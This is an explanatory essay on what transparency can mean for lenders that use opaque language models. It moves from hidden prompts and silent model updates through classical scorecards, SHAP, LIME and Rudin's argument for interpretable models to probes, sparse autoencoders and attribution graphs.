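# Transparency obligations for deployers of opaque large language models

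## What is a deployer, and what can it not see?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large quantities of text to write text, such as answers, summaries, program code and recommendations. Most organisations that use such models did not build them. A bank, a hospital or a tax office typically pays for access to a model that a specialised company has trained. Each of these organisations is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, whether or not it built the system. The company that trained the model is the developer. (European Union law also uses the term "provider" for whoever puts a model or system on the market under its own name.) Lawmakers and supervisors expect deployers to be transparent, which means telling people when a model plays a part, knowing the limits of what they are using, and in some settings giving a person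 the reasons for a decision. Deployers have trouble meeting that expectation because they usually cannot inspect the model, and even the developer, which can inspect it, cannot fully explain how it arrives at its outputs.

### The chain from developer to applicant

Several firms may stand between a model's developer and the person whom a decision affects. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which "upstream" organisations supply something that "downstream" ones need. Its map, compiled from more than 13,000 public documents, contains about 9,700 organisations, from chip designers and cloud companies through model developers to application builders, business users and consumers. For a loan applicant, the most important of these are the developer, the lender that uses the model, and sometimes an integrator, which builds a product on another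 firm's model and sells it to deployers.

An organisation in such a chain tends to know its immediate suppliers and not much beyond them. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, model the chain as a graph and assume that each participant can see only a fixed number of steps upstream. Participants therefore miss interactions between more distant suppliers, and longer chains leave more room for these. For example, the data used to train a general model may overlap with the dataset used to adapt it to a task. The finished model may then be overconfident on the shared material, and the firm that combined the model and dataset has no reason to check. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what a participant can see the "accountability horizon".

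Commercial confidentiality probably explains much of why firms don't share information with each other, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). But a firm may also be unaware that it has created a risk, and so be unable to disclose it. Developers can lack information about deployers too. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that developers build models without necessarily knowing what anyone will use them for.

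### What a lender sends and what comes back

A consumer lender, for example, might send every loan application to a closed-weight model. Outsiders can query such a model but cannot obtain its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes. The lender's software uses an API to send requests to the developer's computers and receive replies.

Current practice is close to this. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that firms have begun to use mortgage agents alongside human loan officers. The best closed-weight model had an F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, of 80.8% on the paper's benchmark. The paper also reports systematic biases in how models judged the foreignness of people with non-English names. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes an intern's work at Erste Bank in Austria on a narrower task,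 checking loan applications against lending policy. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), a fairness audit, gave real American mortgage applications to four language models and asked each for a decision and for reasons as numbered codes.

The lender's request contains a standing instruction, or system prompt, which tells the model to act as a credit analyst, lists the lender's criteria and sets the format of the answer. It also contains the application: income, existing debts, employment, the amount requested and perhaps a letter in the applicant's own words. The model returns a short text that might recommend refusal and give a high debt-to-income ratio and a short credit history as the reasons. A loan officer reads the text and decides whether to lend.

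The model generates that text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It converts all the text so far into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic with its weights, and calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Suppose that, at the point where the recommendation belongs, "refuse" has a probability of 0.7 and "approve" 0.3. Software that always picks the most likely token will recommend refusing the applicant, while software that draws at random will recommend approving about three in ten identical applicants. No line of code sets a minimum income; the probabilities depend on the text and the model's weights. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) gives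 the number of weights as 117 million for OpenAI's GPT-1 of 2018 and a trillion for Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

### What stays hidden

The lender cannot see the model's weights or its training data. Getting the weights would not give it the data, because they do not by default link back to the texts that shaped them, as Hohensinner and colleagues note.

The developer may have written a system prompt that takes precedence over the lender's own. Neumann and colleagues describe layers of such prompts in which each party can usually read only its own, so a lender that buys a finished product from an integrator usually can't see the integrator's prompt either. The lender can't rely on asking the model, because some suppliers instruct models to keep these prompts confidential. There is evidence that text in a system prompt can affect decisions. When the researchers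 moved the same demographic information from the user's message into the system prompt, all six commercial models they tested described groups with more bias, and rankings in resource-allocation tasks could move further from the baseline. Because the researchers could vary only the layer that deployers control, the experiment doesn't show what any developer's hidden instructions actually do.

Many current models also produce a long stretch of working text, called "reasoning", before they answer. A loan officer might want to read it, but the lender does not receive it, despite paying for it by the token. In a sample reply in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning that the customer cannot see, though some models offer an optional summary. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, describes a similar arrangement.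 No setting returns the raw text, and a different model writes the summary. On the newest Claude models, as on OpenAI's, the summary is off until the customer asks for it. On several of these Claude models, a request that tries to get the reasoning included in the answer may be refused.

The lender also may not know whether it is still using the model it tested. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timetable. GPT-5, for example, is due to leave the API on 11 December 2026, after notice in June. This notice lets the lender plan, although it must check the replacement's behaviour afresh. Providers may also make changes without notice, which the lender cannot plan for. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, cost savings and infrastructure work among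 the motives for such changes, and cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompts of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

It is harder to say how common such changes are. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent hourly queries to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download but which the study accessed through hosting companies. The study had no independent record against which to check its detections, and two hosts declined to share details. Only three of the suspected changes affected closed-weight models like the lender's, so silent changes to such models are a real possibility, but the study does not show that they are frequent.

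The other parties each have different partial information. The developer has the weights and the raw reasoning, but does not know how much the loan officer relied on the recommendation. The lender learns which borrowers repay, but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The applicant sees a letter and may not know that a model was involved.

### Five things called transparency

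A call for the lender to "be transparent" could mean any of the following.

| Kind of transparency | In the lender's case | Who has most use for it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI is in use | A statement on the form or in the decision letter that a model took part | The applicant |
| Documentation | The developer's written account of the model's training, intended uses, test results and limits | The lender's purchasing and risk staff; regulators |
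| Explanation of one output | The factors behind this particular refusal | The applicant, who may want to contest it; the loan officer, who must accept or overrule the recommendation |
| Behavioural evidence | A record of what the model returns when someone varies the input, for instance by changing only the applicant's name | Auditors; regulators; the lender itself |
| Internal transparency | An understanding of the computation inside the model that produces the recommendation | An auditor or regulator who needs to rule out a pattern that tests could miss |

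Having one of these does not guarantee the others. The lender could print a notice on every letter, keep a 200-page document from the developer on file and attach two reasons to each refusal without anyone understanding the computation. The reasons might also be wrong. An explanation is faithful only if it names the factors that produced the output, and a language model can write a convincing explanation without naming them.

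For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people: 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders (developers, and product teams that put models into products) and 56 policymakers. Respondents rated the importance of thirteen features, from source citations to independent audits, and said whether a tool they used offered them. All three groups rated almost every feature as important, but only 28% of end-users said that current practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

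Part of the difference is in documentation. Of the builders, 73% knew of or had used system cards, the reports developers publish about a model or product, compared with 29% of end-users. Notice of AI use, which legislators often call "transparency", was a priority for a third of policymakers but only 13 to 15% of the other two groups.

Needs also varied with the task. For an everyday query, 12% of end-users put a statement of what the tool should not be used for among their three most useful features, compared with 44% for a health query. When builders had to choose between models for a product, roughly as a lender does when it buys access, 77% picked at least one item such as training-data information, evaluation results or an independent audit, compared with 56% in the everyday case.

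The survey had no separate group of auditors, staff reviewers or loan applicants. Its end-users could mostly stop using a chatbot they distrusted, but an applicant can't opt out of a lender's model. The results are therefore a weak guide to how much an applicant needs an explanation or a way to appeal. The availability figures are also based on what respondents believed, and 121 of the 400 could not say whether independent audits of their tool existed.

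### Secrecy, expertise and scale

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies and states keep some systems secret. Some people lack the technical skill to understand a system even when they can inspect it. Some opacity also comes from how machine-learning systems compute at the scale that makes them useful. Burrell illustrated this third source with a spam filter and a network that recognised handwritten digits. Both were tiny by present standards, but their mathematics still did not match the kind of reasons people give one another.

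Much of what the lender cannot see is secret in Burrell's sense. The developer has the training data, the weights, the hidden instructions, the raw reasoning text and the history of changes, and could release any of them, but it has motives not to. Smith and colleagues mention competition, intellectual property and exposure to copyright claims, and Anthropic says it returns only summaries of the reasoning partly to prevent misuse. A contract or a statute could require disclosure despite these motives, and disclosure would solve this part of the problem.

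Disclosure helps less when the problem is a lack of expertise. A loan officer who receives a system card full of benchmark scores may learn nothing from it. In the survey, even end-users who knew of system cards rated them less useful than builders did, at 69 out of 100 against 80. Training staff, hiring experts, or writing a document for non-experts can help.

Even if the developer published everything and the lender hired the developer's best engineers, the scale of the computation would remain an obstacle. The engineers would have perhaps a trillion numbers, none of them labelled "income" or "debt". They would also have the training text. FineWeb, a public dataset that Hohensinner and colleagues cite, contains 15 trillion tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 85,000 years to finish it. The engineers could rerun the refusal and recover every multiplication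 behind it, but this would not give them a reason to put in the applicant's letter. Interpretability researchers try to turn the arithmetic into reasons, and have only partly succeeded.

*Hidden in the Reasons* reports a small-scale audit from close to that position. Its four models were open-weight, had only seven or eight billion weights each and ran on a university computing cluster, so the researchers had access to all the weights. But for the audit they extracted only the decision and the reason codes from each response.

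## What did transparency mean for classical statistical models?

Long before language models, lenders rated applicants with scorecards, short formulas that estimate risk from a few facts about a person. A scorecard might have a dozen weights, compared with a trillion in a language model. Each weight belongs to a named input, so anyone who has the weights can work out why an applicant scored badly. On a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, the lawyers Forrest and Gressel describe this as what transparency used to mean. With an older single-task model, they say, a person could see which inputs counted and how much, and could remove one, such as race or gender. Their description excludes neural networks, but it still overstates the transparency of the models that lenders, courts and credit bureaus relied on. Some of those models were secret, and others were hard to interpret even when disclosed.

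### A scorecard worked by hand

The standard method behind a scorecard is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an event, here a borrower's default. If the probability of default is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one default for every four loans repaid. The logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, can take any value, positive or negative, so the model can calculate it by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results to a constant. A computer finds the weights that make the known outcomes of past loans most probable.

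Here is an invented scorecard with three inputs:

log-odds of default = −3.0 + 0.04 × credit utilisation (%) + 0.5 × missed payments − 0.02 × months in current job

Credit utilisation is the share of available credit that an applicant is already using. Someone who uses 80% of it, has missed two payments and has been in the same job for 10 months gets −3.0 + 3.2 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 1.0. The formula 1/(1 + e^−1.0) turns this back into a probability of 73%. The average applicant, with 30% utilisation, 0.2 missed payments and 60 months in the job, gets −2.9, which corresponds to a probability of 5%.

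The gap between the two is 3.9, and it splits exactly into three parts. Each part is the difference between the two people on one input, multiplied by that input's weight.

| Input | Applicant | Average applicant | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation (%) | 80 | 30 | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| Months in current job | 10 | 60 | −0.02 | 1.0 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
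| Total | | | | 3.9 |

If the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 20%, it refuses this applicant. The last column gives the reasons for the letter, in order: high credit utilisation, short employment and missed payments. *Comment for 1002.9*, official guidance from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, allows a lender to choose its reasons this way. The letter need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

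The same guidance lets the lender compare the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 60% utilisation, half a missed payment and 55 months in the job, which puts their risk at 19%. The gap is now 2.45, of which short employment accounts for 0.9, utilisation for 0.8 and missed payments for 0.75. Short employment becomes the first reason in the letter, although the applicant and the weights have not changed. So even with a model this simple, the lender must choose a comparison group before it can rank the reasons.

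### Three meanings of "transparent"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished three ways a model can be transparent.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from its inputs and weights in a reasonable time. The scorecard qualifies because it needs only three multiplications and a sum, but one with 300 inputs would not. Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable by nature, because a big one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Researchers who want a simulatable model have to keep it small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limited the depth of the decision trees it tested.

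A model is decomposable if each input, weight and step makes sense on its own. In the scorecard, one more missed payment adds 0.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of default by about 1.65 for any applicant. The probability of default rises by different amounts, from 5% to 8% for the average applicant and from 73% to 82% for the refused one. But the scorecard is decomposable only because its inputs are understandable. If the lender replaced "months in current job" with an "employment stability index" bought from a data broker, the applicant would learn very little from the weight on that index.

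Algorithmic transparency concerns how the model learned its weights. With logistic regression, one can normally prove that training ends at a single best set of weights, so two analysts with the same data will produce the same scorecard. The proof fails if one input duplicates another. Deep neural networks have no such guarantee, though their training works well in practice.

Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. Lipton also remarks that humans are not transparent in any of the three senses. A loan officer can explain a decision only afterwards, and nobody can check that explanation against the workings of the officer's brain. Researchers call this a post-hoc explanation, and they have developed ways to produce one for models too large to read.

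### Shapley values, SHAP and LIME

Some lenders have moved from scorecards to boosted trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether utilisation is above 60%. Boosting adds up many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Boosted trees generally outperform deep neural networks on tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet), according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026).

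Boosted trees appeal to lenders because the effect of one input can depend on the others. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of 85% credit utilisation. A conventional scorecard gives it the same value in a fifteen-year credit history with no late payments as in a two-year history with several. Boosted trees can treat the two cases differently, but then utilisation has no single weight, so the lender can't split the difference between two people's scores among the inputs by multiplying and adding.

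The usual substitute is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. For a credit model, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the score. Imagine revealing the applicant's details to the model one at a time and noting how much the score moves at each step. The movement that belongs to utilisation may depend on what the model already knows, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. For input i, out of n inputs in all:

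φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score when the model has only the inputs in S, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The values for all the inputs add up to the whole gap.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies this to a model's output. SHAP defines v(S) as the model's average output over people who share the applicant's values for the inputs in S. For a linear model with independent inputs, the result is each weight multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average, as shown in the last column of the table above. For other models, the exact calculation quickly becomes impractical, since 30 inputs have more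 than a billion subsets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes the problem as NP-hard, which means no known method solves it quickly in every case.

In practice, software that works with any model samples some of the subsets and usually assumes that the inputs are independent. It then fills in the inputs it treats as unknown with values from other people, so it can end up scoring someone whose balance, credit limit and utilisation contradict each other. Sudjianto and Burakov treat these three inputs as one block to prevent this. A faster version, Tree SHAP, uses the structure of tree models.

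LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generates many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Formally, it picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g matches the real model f, πₓ weights copies by their closeness to the case x, and Ω penalises complexity. The coefficients of g are the explanation. It holds only near the case, and if the real model is strongly nonlinear even there, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. Because the copies are a random sample, the explanation also carries sampling error, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook.

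These methods can still be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers and had nothing to do with religion. The accuracy figure alone would have hidden this. (Both methods are much less dependable on language models.)

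Ranking the reasons for a refusal by Shapley value can produce a poor refusal letter even when the values are correct. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure of this kind, which researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed and which uses a form of Shapley value. Suppose that a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 to an applicant's log-odds, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5 on their own. The Shapley value divides the 4 equally, giving 2 each to credit history and utilisation, so a letter with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. If the utilisation figure was a clerical error, correcting it alone would remove the full 4, but the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

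Ranking each input by the effect of changing it alone does not solve the problem. If a penalty applies when either of two inputs is wrong, and both are, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so the letter would mention neither.

The choice of comparison group also matters more here than in the small scorecard. Sudjianto and Burakov trained boosted trees on simulated credit records and explained each refusal by comparing the applicant with people who had narrowly passed. When they switched from a broad sample of these people to those with records most like the applicant's, the leading reason changed for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula from their simulation changed it for only about 7%.

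In their most striking case, a borrower had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of the available credit. Compared with the broad sample, which also used 53% on average, late payments contributed 1.87 to the gap and credit use slightly favoured the borrower. The similar borrowers had all paid late too but used only 27% of their credit, and compared with them, credit use contributed 1.14 and late payments 0.61. They picked this case because it was extreme, and real credit records may behave differently from simulated ones. Still, a lender could defend either comparison, and the borrower would get different advice depending on which one the lender used.

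### How open were the older models?

Many people scored by a classical model never saw its weights. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for models too complicated for anyone to understand and for models that a company keeps secret. COMPAS, which American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is secret. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it.

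Germany's main credit bureau, SCHUFA, holds data on about 68 million people and for years kept its formula secret too. In 2022 it released an online simulator with 1,800 combinations of answers but kept the real calculation confidential (Basic Thinking, *Score Simulator so will die Schufa ihr Image aufpolieren*, 2022). The old score used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*. In March 2026 SCHUFA replaced it with a score of 100 to 999 points based on twelve criteria. Consumers can add up the points themselves, and SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score.

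The new score is simulatable in Lipton's sense, but complaints have continued. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German federation of consumer organisations, collects advice-centre cases from March to May 2026. One consumer with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts complained about a score of 695. Another asked what their home had to do with their finances. Others had asked why their rating fell and received only general explanations. vzbv cautions that its cases cannot show how common such problems are. The cases do suggest that people who can check the arithmetic may still want to know why moving house should lower their score, a reason they can't find in the arithmetic.

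Published weights can also mislead when inputs overlap. Suppose the lender adds a fourth input to the scorecard, the number of reminder letters it has sent, and it sends exactly one for each missed payment. The original weight of 0.5 could stay on missed payments, split into 0.25 on each input, or become 0.9 on missed payments and −0.4 on reminders. All three versions give every applicant the same score. But in the third, missed payments rank above short employment as a reason for refusal, and reminder letters seem to make people safer borrowers.

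Real inputs rarely match so exactly, but when they nearly do, small changes in the data can shift the weights considerably. In Lipton's medical example, a model may link vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its other inputs include signs of old age or weak immunity. One remedy is to retrain the model on every possible subset of inputs and average the results, which *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) calls a brute-force method.

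Several different models may also perform equally well. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) recalls an experiment by the statistician Leo Breiman, who retrained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points. He found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on test data, each giving "a different picture" of the problem. Statisticians call a set of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

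For a loan applicant, this can mean that one model refuses the loan and another, just as accurate, approves it. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier researchers who called this a "crisis of justifiability". Both models may also refuse the loan, but for different reasons. A lender that refits its model every year may switch from one such model to another, and *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) warns that reasons that change with each refit create a compliance risk.

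### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin would address most of these difficulties by building simple models instead of explaining complicated ones. She argues that when a decision can do serious harm, organisations should use models whose form people can understand, such as short rule lists, scorecards with few inputs, or models in which risk can only rise as debt rises.

Rudin's argument depends on rejecting the common belief that an interpretable model must predict less well. She calls this a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. On such data, she writes, logistic regression and rule lists often do about as well as boosted trees and neural networks once analysts have prepared the data properly. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came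 from understanding the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again, which is easier with a model people can read.

Cynthia Rudin's best-known comparison is between COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, and a list of three rules produced by CORELS, a program that searches for the best short rule list. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar error rates. The length of the COMPAS questionnaire also makes data-entry errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error.

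Rudin also objects to post-hoc explanations in principle. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model, so any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. The explanation may even use different inputs from the model. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

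She proposes two possible rules. The stronger would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She concedes that good interpretable models take more expertise and computing, that many organisations lack the staff to build them, and that companies can't easily charge for a model that is just a list of three rules.

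Later evidence on accuracy is mixed but close to Rudin's position. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she co-wrote, repeats that interpretable models do not generally lose accuracy and extends the claim to computer vision. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two tests by others. In one, on 16 pharmaceutical classification tasks, opaque models that combine many smaller ones were more accurate, but by a limited margin. The other, on public-policy problems, found no direct trade-off with accuracy, but also found that the interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. That is a problem for Rudin's position because interpretable models are meant to be easier to explain.

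Lipton had anticipated part of this. A linear model often needs heavily processed inputs to match a neural network's performance, and a short formula made of obscure inputs is not decomposable. He also warned against giving up predictive power for transparency without good reason, for instance in medicine, where better predictions could improve care.

Her objection in principle seems too strong for a refusal letter. A letter that names two main factors isn't meant to reproduce the model, so it can be right about those factors while leaving out everything else. Shanklin and colleagues make the related point that whether an explanation is faithful depends on what one takes it to mean and which comparison one uses to test it. An interpretable model still leaves a choice of comparison, as the two rankings from the three-input scorecard showed, but it lets an outsider see that choice and redo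 the calculation.

Most of a loan application is structured data of the kind Rudin had in mind. A lender that uses a language model could follow her weaker rule with little effort. It could fit a scorecard to its own past loans, run the scorecard and the language model on loans whose outcomes it knows, and see how much accuracy, if any, the language model adds. The applicant's letter is a harder case, because a scorecard can use it only after someone has turned it into numbers.

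## Can anyone explain how a frontier model works inside?

Nobody can yet fully explain how a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) arrives at its outputs. Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Researchers can explain parts of some outputs and can sometimes detect things inside a model that never appear in its text. Developers do much of this work because they have the weights and can record every number a model computes. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to describe a model's computation in terms that people can follow.

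### Why reading the weights is not enough

Each weight in a scorecard applies to a named input, but nearly all the weights in a language model apply to activations, which are numbers the model calculated one step earlier. Small units called neurons compute many of these activations. If one neuron were active only when a text mentioned debt, and another only when it mentioned a job, an analyst could label the neurons and read the weights between them much like a scorecard.

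A neuron often responds to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

Here is an invented network that stores three concepts in two neurons:

| Concept in the text | Neuron A | Neuron B |
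|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1.0 | 0 |
| Gambling | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Nursing | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If neuron A's activation is −0.5, the text could be about gambling or nursing, and neuron B's activation is needed to tell which. Multiplying the two activations by the numbers in a concept's row and adding the results gives a score for that concept. A text about debt alone scores 1 for debt and −0.5 for each of the others. A text about debt and gambling produces activations of 0.5 and 0.87, which score 0.5 for both of those concepts and −1 for nursing. Both concepts can still be detected, but each scores half of what it would alone. A text about all three produces two zeros, the same as a text about none of them.

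A network can therefore store more concepts than it has neurons, if few of them come up together. To find these concepts, an analyst has to look for patterns across neurons, like the rows of the table. Researchers call such a pattern a feature.

Some researchers now think the field gave up on single neurons too early. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, pushes the model towards the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but the neuron's contribution is the same for both and easy to interpret. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

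The start-up Goodfire has published similar results. Its researchers removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model, and prediction error rose by only 2.9%, according to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). The same post notes that nobody outside the leading developers knows whether these techniques work on models with unpublished designs. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (The Information, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work during talks about buying Goodfire or partnering with it.

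If these results hold for larger models, labelling the parts will become easier, but explaining a decision would still mean following many parts at once. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

### Linear probes

The cheapest way to look for a particular concept is a linear probe. This is the logistic regression behind the scorecard, with a model's activations as the inputs. A researcher collects texts that have some property and texts that lack it, runs the model on them all, and records the activations h at one layer. A computer then finds weights w and a constant b for which

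p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out close to 1 for texts with the property and close to 0 for the rest. The term w·h means each activation multiplied by its weight, all added together. For any new text, the probe outputs one probability.

Probes can work very well. In a 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one on 4,046 examples to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2, an open-weight model with nine billion weights. They then tested it on a harder set of 3,850 examples. Some harmful requests in the test came with jailbreaks (wording that tricks a model into complying) that were absent from the probe's training data. Some harmless requests looked dangerous, such as one asking for synonyms of the words in a harmful text. Given one harmful and one harmless request from the test set, the probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time.

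The developer of the lender's model could train a similar probe to detect whether the model represents an applicant as foreign. This would be worth knowing because *MortarBench* found biases about names. But a high score would show only that the activations contain this information. The model might not use it in the recommendation.

To find out, the developer has to intervene, for example by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along w, letting the model continue, and comparing the recommendations. If "refuse" drops from 70% to 40%, something in that pattern affected the decision. The pattern may also carry related information, such as the language of the applicant's letter, so the drop would not prove that foreignness itself was the cause. The experiment would not reveal how the model inferred foreignness, or what accounts for the remaining 40%. A probe also can detect only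 a property that somebody thought to test for and could supply examples of.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to find a model's features without anyone naming them in advance. It is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It converts the activations h into a much longer list of feature strengths a₁, a₂, and so on, none of them negative, and then tries to rebuild h from that list. Each feature i has its own pattern dᵢ, like a row in the table above, and the reconstruction ĥ is the sum of every aᵢ × dᵢ. In its basic form, training minimises

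‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The squared difference penalises a poor reconstruction. The sum penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the weight of this second penalty. The second penalty is needed because the invented network works only when few concepts occur together, and researchers assume the same is true of real models. On the invented network, a successful autoencoder would find three features that match the three rows.

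Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. For a loan application, the output would be a list of active features with labels such as "late payment" or "change of job". As with a probe, someone can then weaken or strengthen a feature inside the model and see whether the recommendation changes.

It is hard to know whether the features a sparse autoencoder finds are the ones the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, yet accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well while missing about nine in ten of its features.

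The DeepMind team tested autoencoders on the same harmful requests as its probe. It reasoned that if the features are real, a detector that uses only a few of them should ignore irrelevant quirks of the training data and cope better with unfamiliar jailbreaks. In the tests, no single feature could separate even the training examples. A detector with about 20 features handled the training data and similar test data, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the reconstruction ĥ also did worse than probes trained on h, which suggests that the autoencoders had lost relevant information.

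Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues were unsure of the cause. "Harmful intent" may not break down into a few simple concepts, or the autoencoders may have learned the concepts badly. In hindsight, they also doubted whether even a perfect autoencoder should beat a probe at this task. They did find the method useful in one way, because its features showed that only the harmless training examples contained questions, a shortcut the probe might otherwise have learned. But other groups reported disappointing results at about the same time, and the team stopped prioritizing basic research on autoencoders.

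A probe can only look for a factor that someone has named, but a lender would most like to learn about factors nobody suspected, so the comparison with probes doesn't quite address the lender's main concern. Autoencoders are a way to look for such factors. On this evidence, though, the lender could not assume that a factor missing from an autoencoder's list was missing from the model.

### Attribution graphs

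An attribution graph is an attempt to show how features lead to an output such as "refuse", which a list of features does not show. It is a diagram of which features strengthened or weakened which others as the model produced one output token.

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the model can relate "80%" to "credit utilisation" several words earlier. The multilayer perceptron consists of neurons that process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for the perceptrons that is made of features. As with a sparse autoencoder, the training penalises poor reconstruction and the use of many features, but the substitute has to reproduce the perceptrons' effect on the activations, and a feature in one layer can contribute directly to all later layers. They call the model with this substitute in place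 of its perceptrons a replacement model.

The replacement is only approximate. On a small 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases, excluding cases that were easy for the original or that it got wrong. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement by copying the original's attention patterns and adding "error nodes", which are numbers that make up the remaining difference between the two models but that nobody can interpret. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, although it may compute it differently.

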